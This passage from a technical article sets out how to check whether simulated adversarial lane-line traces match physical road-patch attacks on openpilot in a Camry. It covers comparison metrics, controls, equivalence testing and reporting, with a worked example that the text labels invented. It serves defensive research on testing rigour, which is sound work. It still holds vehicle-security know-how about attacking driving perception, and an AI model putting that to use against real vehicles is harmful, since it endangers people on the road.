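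The survey therefore gives no general rate at which vehicle-in-the-loop tests and fully physical tests reach the same verdict. Its examples show why it matters what a test is compared against. Tettamanti and colleagues drove a real vehicle inside a traffic simulation, but compared its behaviour with the same manoeuvres in simulation. Fremont and colleagues specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle, which is closer to the comparison needed for the Camry result. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for new sets of paired simulated and physical runs, with every combination of pass and fail reported.

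Those combinations include two kinds of disagreement. *False confidence* means a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a *false alarm* means the reverse. If the Camry hit the boxes with an injected trace but would have stayed in its lane on a real patch, that was a false alarm. If a defence stopped an injected attack but not the real one, that would create false confidence. An overall rate of agreement doesn't show which mistake the method tends to make, and false confidence could put people in danger.

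Other researchers often can't repeat these checks, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code, data or other material. The dirty-road study published code, but without instructions for the Camry runs.

The survey also discusses replacing detections at the boundary between perception and planning. This makes the cause of a difference easier to isolate, but ideal detections don't test how the planner handles realistic perception errors. Parts that match reality separately may still not match it when combined, because of timing, feedback and simultaneous errors. End-to-end systems may have no such boundary.

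### What safety assessors ask of virtual evidence

Safety assessors must also decide when to accept a partly virtual test. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe has issued guidelines on a New Assessment/Test Method (NATM) for automated driving. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the scenarios compared.

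The guidelines cover safety assessment, not academic research on attacks, but they are a useful standard for the Camry test. Under the NATM approach, the researchers would have to justify extending their scale-model result from single views to a whole swerve, from indoor light to daylight, and from a 12-metre patch to the 70-metre one in the simulator.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for consumers, also accepts some virtual tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues report that its protocol requires testers to qualify their model and verify results physically, but lets them assume ideal perception within the specified procedure. This is a precedent for bypassing perception, but the survey stresses that such a test doesn't establish that perception is robust, which is what an attack on perception challenges.

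Repeating a virtual test doesn't remove the need for a physical comparison, because extra runs reduce the uncertainty from random variation but not from mistakes in the model. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that results are not independent evidence if the tests share modelling errors. As far as the published accounts show, all ten attacked Camry runs used the same trace. The runs show how the car responded to that trace ten times, but any mistake in how the simulator drew the patch would have affected all of them.

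A successful comparison can also go out of date. Retraining a network, replacing a sensor model or modifying the vehicle may change which differences matter, so Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend checking after each change which earlier evidence still applies. There is no settled way to report this evidence yet. ASAM, which develops standards for simulation and testing, has a project on measuring simulation quality but had not released a standard by October 2026.

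## How to check that an injected trace matches a physical attack

Sato and colleagues had no recording of a full-size patch from a moving car, so they could not compare their injected lane lines with those a real patch produces. A team with a closed track could make such a recording fairly safely, because false lane lines are dangerous only while the car is steering by them. The five steps below combine methods from vehicle security, crash simulation and medical statistics.

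### Step 1: Record the outputs under the real attack

A tester can check whether the attack produces the outputs they plan to inject by recording the network's outputs on a real drive. With the automatic steering disengaged, a driver can drive manually over a printed patch while a program logs what the network detects. This tests the patch in real light, from a moving camera, and with the network's own memory of earlier frames. The Camry's 28 mph minimum applied to engaging openpilot, so it shouldn't limit a drive in which openpilot only records.

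Slower tests are easier to arrange but less realistic. At 5 mph a car moves 11 centimetres between frames, compared with 63 at 28 mph, so successive images are more alike than they would be in a real attack.

In their 2025 cruise-control study, Zhou and colleagues logged predictions made under attack while the Lexus was moving. They ran a copy of the network that detects the vehicle ahead alongside the original. Twenty times a second, the original received the ordinary camera image, and the copy received the same image with the attack patch added. A program saved the two sets of predictions in separate files. Across four scenarios, in which the vehicle ahead held its speed, slowed down or sped up, the patch increased the predicted distance by an average of 15.3 metres.

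With the cloned network, both predictions come from the same instant, position and light, so any difference between them comes from the patch. Two separate drives, one with an attack and one without, cannot match that closely.

Zhou and colleagues added the patch to the image, not to the physical scene. The 15.3 metres therefore don't reflect any changes that printing, the surroundings or the camera might make to a physical patch. This method suits the malicious software they were studying, but it doesn't fully test whether a printed patch would work.

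The false distances also did not affect the Lexus, so it did not speed up as it would have in a real attack. The logged errors are therefore more reliable for the start of an attack than for its last second.

Before driving, Zhou and colleagues had parked the Lexus behind another vehicle at distances from 10 to 50 metres, in five-metre steps. The average error was 16.2 metres, close to the result on the road, so the parked test estimated the average well for this attack. They concluded that an error of that size could well cause a collision, because errors above 10 metres had led to sudden acceleration and collisions in their simulations. But an error that averages 16 metres could still be below 10 metres when the car has to brake.

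A team studying a road patch could first drive over the printed patch and log the live network's outputs, then drive over clean road and draw the patch into the images sent to a copy of the network. If the two sets of outputs differ more than outputs from repeated drives do, the likely causes are printing, sunlight, the lens or an error in the drawing. The copy needs its own memory of earlier frames, because with the live network's memory it would process each attacked image using a history of clean road.

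The outputs also depend on the car's path, and driving straight across the patch produces different outputs from swerving. The team should therefore include passes that roughly repeat the swerve, record the car's position and heading on each, and have the simulator draw the patched road from those same positions. Otherwise, the team could mistake a difference in position for a fault in the simulated patch. On the same passes, it can log any warnings from the carmaker's own system as a partial check on containment.

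If no physical recording is possible, drawing the attack into real camera images is better than rendering the whole scene. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that mixing real and virtual content in this way raised the structural similarity between test images and real ones from 0.21 to 0.93, where 1 means identical. This score compares only the images and doesn't measure how closely the perception outputs match.

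### Step 2: Compare the traces frame by frame

Let pₜ be one perception output in frame *t* under the physical attack, such as the position of the lane's midline 15 metres ahead. Let rₜ be the same output in the simulated trace. Their difference is eₜ = rₜ − pₜ, and the trace has N frames.

| Property | How to calculate it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | b = Σeₜ / N | A steady error keeps pulling the car the same way |
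| Spread | s = √(Σ(eₜ − b)² / (N − 1)) | It shows how much the disagreement varies between frames |
| Persistence | φ = Σ(eₜ − b)(eₜ₋₁ − b) / Σ(eₜ − b)² | Errors that last add up, while brief ones mostly cancel |
| Dropouts | Share of frames with no detection, and the longest run of them | Tracking software can bridge a short gap but not a long one |
| Confidence | The same calculations, applied to the confidence and uncertainty scores | Openpilot used these scores to weight the lane lines |
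| Delay | The shift, in frames, at which the two traces correlate best | A late trace moves the swerve down the road |

Persistence, or how much of one frame's error carries into the next, is easy to overlook. Suppose the errors have a spread of 10 centimetres. If each frame's error is independent of the last, the average error over 20 frames typically varies by about 2 centimetres. If each frame keeps 90% of the previous frame's error, the average varies by about 7 centimetres. The second trace disturbs the steering far more, even though both traces have the same bias and spread.

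The 2019 openpilot network gave a position for every lane line in every frame, so a lost line would show up as low confidence, not as a missing position. A team that compared only positions would miss it. The team also needn't weight all 1,155 numbers equally. Sato and Chen point out that points near the car matter more for steering than distant ones, and that the lines of the car's own lane matter more than those of neighbouring lanes.

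Two drives over the same patch will also differ, so the team should first run these calculations on pairs of physical recordings. A difference of 5 centimetres between a simulated trace and a physical one is a good match if physical traces differ from each other by 6 centimetres, but a poor one if they differ by 1.

The result of this check may apply to only one network. Ul Haq and colleagues paired simulated drives with stretches of real driving that had similar steering, and found a match for 92 of 100 simulated drives. They then compared each network's average steering error on the simulated and real drives in each pair. For the Autumn and Komanda networks, the two averages were within 2.5° of each other in about 96% of pairs. For Chauffeur, this was true of only 66%, and in the other pairs its error was always larger on the simulated images. The researchers suggest that Chauffeur may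 have overfitted to the texture of real images.

Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that simulated images could reliably replace real ones because the differences averaged 2° or less for all three networks. That tolerance looks generous, because errors below 1° caused a lane departure in one of their own closed-loop tests.

#### A single score for two curves

Engineers who simulate crashes often have to compare a measured curve with a calculated one. ISO's *Road vehicles — Objective rating metric for non-ambiguous signals* (2024), known as ISO/TS 18571, defines a score from 0 to 1 for this purpose:

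R = 0.4Z + 0.2E_P + 0.2E_M + 0.2E_S

The corridor score, Z, uses an inner and an outer band around the test curve, set at 5% and 50% of that curve's largest value. A simulated point scores 1 inside the inner band and 0 outside the outer band. Between them, the score falls with the square of the distance left to the outer band. The phase score, E_P, falls as the delay between the curves grows, and reaches 0 when the delay is 20% of the recording. E_M compares the curves' size after an algorithm stretches and compresses time to line up the peaks, and E_S compares their slopes. A score above 0.94 is excellent, above 0.80 good, and above 0.58 fair, and lower scores are poor.

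For lane lines, the score would catch a sideways offset better than a delay. Suppose a patch shifts the midline by up to one metre, and the simulated trace is always 20 centimetres too far left. The bands are then 5 and 50 centimetres wide on each side, and the corridor score is ((50 − 20) / (50 − 5))² = 0.44. Even if the trace scored perfectly on everything else, its overall score would be 0.78, which rates only as "fair". A delay of two frames in a 40-frame trace would lower the overall score by just 0.05, through the phase score, although at 28 mph it moves the swerve 1.25 metres down the road.

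ISO validated the method on forces, moments and accelerations, and treats other uses as possible but outside its scope. The slope calculation also averages nine neighbouring points, which cover 0.4 seconds at 20 frames a second, so it would smooth out short disturbances. The score is a convenient summary, but a team should also publish the separate measurements.

#### Statistical models of perception error

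Comparing one trace with one recording covers only one possible outcome of the attack. A *perception error model*, like the one Piazzoni and colleagues used in place of simulated sensors, describes the whole range of errors.

*CoPEM* (2022) splits such a model into the probability that the software detects an object and the distribution of errors in properties such as the object's position. Both depend on conditions. For example, the detection rate can be lower and the errors larger for a distant object than for one close in front of the car. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) focuses on random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias, which it describes as common and significant in practice.

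A model also has to include persistence. According to *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the basic approach is to estimate the error at time *t* from the error at time *t* − 1. A simple version is

εₜ = b + φ(εₜ₋₁ − b) + random noise

where εₜ is the error relative to the true lane, and b and φ are now its bias and persistence. More elaborate versions use recurrent neural networks to capture errors that last longer.

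A team could fit such a model to its recordings of the physical patch and check whether the simulated trace falls within the range the model predicts. It could also generate and inject a hundred different traces, which would be much better evidence than repeating a single one. However, if every recording comes from a cloudy afternoon, the generated traces will represent only those conditions. And if the team models lane positions and confidence separately, it can generate combinations that the network would never output.

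Even outputs that match closely in one test may not match under other conditions. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, asked whether perception software relies on the same evidence in a real image and its synthetic copy. They tested ten image generators with three perception systems. Similarity in outputs or appearance was at best a weak and inconsistent predictor of similarity in evidence. For example, a simulated patch might bend the detected lane lines because of its sharp edges, while the printed patch bends them because of its texture. The two patches could then produce the same outputs in the test but different outputs in rain.

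### Step 3: Compare what the traces make the car do

A difference in perception matters only if it changes how the car drives. The team can check this in simulation, without anyone riding in a real car, by feeding the physical and simulated traces into the same planning and steering software, connected to the same simulated car. They can then compare the steering commands, the sideways deviation and how long the car takes to leave the lane.

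Sato and Chen define the deviation as

max |Lₜ − Cₜ|

where Lₜ is the car's sideways position at time *t*, Cₜ is the middle of the lane there, and the maximum covers a fixed period, one second in their study. Under attack, the correlation between this deviation and the standard accuracy score ranged from −0.27 to 0.08 across four detectors, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for their single-frame substitute. Some of the higher correlation may come from the method, since under attack they calculated the substitute from frames along the path that the attacked car had already taken.

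A small deviation is good, so a useful accuracy score should correlate negatively with deviation. Without an attack, it did, at −0.57 to −0.65. Sato and Chen seem mistaken in interpreting this as a sign that improving accuracy may have made driving worse. Their stronger evidence against the accuracy score is that the correlation nearly disappears under attack.

Two traces can differ little on average and still lead to different outcomes because steering errors accumulate. The rows below use the car from the earlier replay calculation, travelling at 28 mph with a 2.8-metre wheelbase and a 15:1 steering ratio, and assume that nothing corrects its course. In each row, the steering wheel is off by half a degree in every frame for four seconds.

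| Direction of the error | Sideways movement after four seconds |
|---|---|
| Always left | 26 cm |
| Left for two seconds, then right for two | 13 cm |
| Alternating left and right every frame | 0.3 cm |

The average size of the error is the same in all three rows. The last two rows also both have zero bias, but the car's movement differs by a factor of 40. In the second row, the early error turns the car, and the later error straightens it only after it has moved across the lane.

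A success threshold can have a similar effect. On a local road, Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it moved the car at least 28.5 centimetres sideways. By that measure, a trace that moves the car 30 centimetres succeeds and a nearly identical one that moves it 27 centimetres fails. The team should therefore report how far the car moved sideways as well as whether it left its lane.

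*Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a more formal way to track how a mismatch spreads through a system. As in the dirty-road study, it assumes that engineers have measured each component separately but never the whole system. The method starts with the distance between the simulated and real inputs. For each component in turn, it finds the largest distance between simulated and real outputs that is consistent with the measurements, then uses that as the input distance for the next component. The result is an upper limit on how often the real system fails.

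An attack study could define "failure" as the car staying in its lane, and the result would then be an upper limit on how often the attack fails. But the method runs through the components once, in order, so a steering loop would need a separate copy of every component for each frame. After 40 frames, the worst-case distance could be too large to be useful. Reeb and colleagues also search only among combinations of the inputs that engineers have measured, so the calculated limit is, strictly speaking, an estimate, and it can't account for lighting in which nobody tested the patch.

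### Step 4: Run controls for the injection itself

The first three steps test whether the trace is right. Controls test whether the injection adds effects of its own.

In the simplest control, the modified program reads the network's live output and writes the same values back through the injection code. The car should then drive exactly as it does with the original software. If it weaves more, the injection code may be delaying the signal or dropping part of it. A one-frame delay would be 50 milliseconds.

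The next control is a trace recorded in the same simulator on the same road without the attack patch. Any drift when this trace is injected comes from replaying a fixed recording or from a mismatch between the simulated road and the real one.

Nascimento and colleagues followed a similar principle in their simulated intersection. They left ordinary sensor noise on in every run and, for the baseline, turned off only the module that added false perceptions. They could therefore attribute any extra collisions to the added errors. A Camry team would need to do the same. If its attacked trace came from a noisy network and its unattacked trace from perfect lane lines, the difference between them would include the effect of the noise as well as the attack.

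The team should also vary the start time and the strength of the attack. If uₜ is the unattacked trace and aₜ the attacked one, along the same path, then

rₜ = uₜ + α(aₜ − uₜ)

gives no attack when α is 0, half the attack when it is 0.5, and all of it when it is 1. Raising α in steps shows how strong the attack has to be before the car hits something. If the car collides at 0.5 and above, a simulator that exaggerates the bend by 20% has not changed the outcome. If it collides only at 0.95, a small error in the simulator could account for the whole result. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* mentions a related approach by Philipp and colleagues, who verified how much perception error a simple driving scenario could tolerate without a collision.

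The team can vary the timing by starting the trace up to a quarter of a second early or late. If all the runs still end in a collision, the result doesn't depend on lucky timing. Otherwise, the team can report the range of start times that leads to a collision.

The comparison needs a control to show that it can detect a bad trace. Safaei and colleagues introduced a known difference in mechanism and confirmed that their method found it, while a comparison of outputs did not. A Camry team could delay a good trace by five frames or shift it by 20 centimetres, then check that steps 2 and 3 detect the change. If they don't, a pass for the original trace is only weak evidence that it matches the physical attack.

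### Step 5: Decide beforehand how close is close enough

Researchers often treat two sets of measurements as the same if a test finds no significant difference between them. But the fewer runs a team makes, the less likely it is to find a difference, so a small sample makes it easier to claim a match. *Automatic Detection of Significant Areas for Functional Data with Directional Error Control* (2015) states that, for curves, failing to find a difference at some moment doesn't show that the difference there is smaller than a chosen limit.

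An *equivalence test* assumes that the injected trace and the physical attack differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The team first chooses a margin Δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. It then tries to reject both the hypothesis that the true difference is at least Δ and the hypothesis that it is at most −Δ. This is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, which *Efficient tests for bio-equivalence in functional data* (2020) traces to a 1987 paper by Schuirmann. At the usual 5% level, the test succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and Δ. Too few runs give a wide interval, so the test fails and the team can't claim a match.

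The team has to set the margin before it sees the data, or it could choose one to fit the result. Step 3 is a sensible basis for the margin. If the simulated swerve carries the car 20 centimetres past the point where it touches an obstacle, a margin of 30 centimetres would be too wide, because the swerve caused by the real patch might fall within that margin without causing contact.

For whole traces, *Equivalence testing for functional data* (Fogarty and Small, 2014) replaces the single margin with an upper and a lower band. Fogarty and Small developed the method to compare devices that measure lung function. The curves count as equivalent if the difference between them, allowing for uncertainty, stays inside the bands throughout. The bands can vary over time, so a team could make them narrow at the start of the swerve, when a steering error has longer to grow into sideways movement, and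 wider towards the end. Fogarty and Small also test whether the two sets of curves vary equally. Equal averages may not be enough, because a simulator that produces the same swerve every time is a poor match for a patch that sometimes fails.

#### What ten collisions in ten runs can show

The Camry hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs. If the true collision rate were *p*, the chance of ten collisions in ten independent runs would be p¹⁰. The exact 95% confidence interval extends down to the rate at which that chance is 2.5%:

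p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

Ten collisions in ten attacked runs are compatible with a true collision rate as low as about 69%. If the injection made no difference, the chance that all ten collisions would fall in the attacked runs and none in the ten normal runs is about 1 in 185,000. The injection clearly caused collisions, but ten runs are too few to show that it causes them nearly every time.

| Runs, all ending in a collision | Lowest rate in the 95% interval |
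|---|---|
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 36 | 90% |
| 72 | 95% |

These limits cover only random variation between runs, not errors in the trace itself.

Collision counts are also a weak way to compare an injected attack with a physical one. Suppose the injected trace causes ten collisions in ten runs, and the physical patch causes seven in ten. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21, so the difference is not significant, even though the rates are 30 percentage points apart. Sideways deviation is more informative because it shows how close each run came to the threshold.

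### An invented example

In this invented example, a team wants to know whether a simulated road patch matches a printed one closely enough to replace it in tests at 28 mph. In the simulator, the patch moves the car 62 centimetres sideways in two seconds. The obstacle will stand 40 centimetres from the side of the car, so the simulated swerve goes 22 centimetres further than it needs to in order to reach it. Before recording anything, the team decides to accept an average difference of up to 15 centimetres between the deviations the two patches cause, which leaves 7 centimetres for variation between runs.

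For step 1, a driver crosses the printed patch 12 times on a closed track, roughly repeating the swerve by hand while the network's outputs go to a log file. The simulator then draws the patched road from the positions recorded on each pass. This gives 12 pairs of 40-frame traces.

In step 2, the team compares the midline 15 metres ahead. The simulated trace is on average 4 centimetres too far left, with a spread of 6 centimetres and a persistence of 0.8, and it runs one frame early. The network's average confidence in the lane lines is 0.80 in the simulator but 0.55 on the track.

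In step 3, the team feeds all 24 traces into the same steering software and simulated car.

| Average result | Printed patch | Simulated patch |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways deviation after two seconds | 55 cm | 62 cm |
| Time to move 28.5 cm | 1.61 s | 1.54 s |

The simulator exaggerates the attack slightly. The lower confidence on the track probably explains part of this, since it makes the steering software give less weight to the bent lines.

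For step 4, the team injects traces into the real car, with a soft obstacle beside the lane. Injecting the live output has no measurable effect. With the unattacked trace, the car drifts 2 centimetres to the left. The full attack causes a collision when it starts on time, and also when it starts 0.2 seconds early or late. The car still hits the obstacle at 70% attack strength but misses it at 60%. The printed patch moved the simulated car 89% as far as the simulated patch did, which is well above the strength needed for a collision.

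In step 5, the average difference in deviation is 7 centimetres, and the 12 differences have a standard deviation of 6 centimetres. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 10.1 centimetres, well inside the margin, so the two patches are equivalent for this purpose. An ordinary significance test would have shown, correctly, that they differ. With only three passes and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would have run from about −3 to 17 centimetres. The ordinary test would then have shown no significant difference, but the team could not have claimed a match.

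All 12 recordings of the printed patch moved the simulated car far enough to reach the obstacle, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. The team can treat the simulated trace as a fair substitute for studying whether the car reaches an obstacle on that track and in that weather. It can't use the trace to test a defence that relies on detecting low confidence, because the simulated confidence values were wrong.

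### What a paper should report

Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend evaluating each claim separately and reporting test set-ups component by component. For an injected trace, a paper should report:

- the injection point, every output that the tester replaced, and every output left live
- the software version, the car, and the vehicle parameters used to make the trace
- which parts of the test were real, recorded or simulated: the scene, other road users, sensing, positioning, the car's movement and the computer running the software
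- how the physical recordings were made, including speed, light, path and number of passes, or a plain statement that there were none
- bias, spread, persistence, dropouts, confidence and delay, with the same figures for pairs of physical recordings
- steering commands, sideways deviation and time to leave the lane for both kinds of trace
- the result of each control, including the weakest attack that still caused a collision
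- the equivalence margin, the reason for it, and when the team set it
- the outcome of every run, with a confidence interval for any rate
- the traces, logs and injection code, or the reason for withholding them
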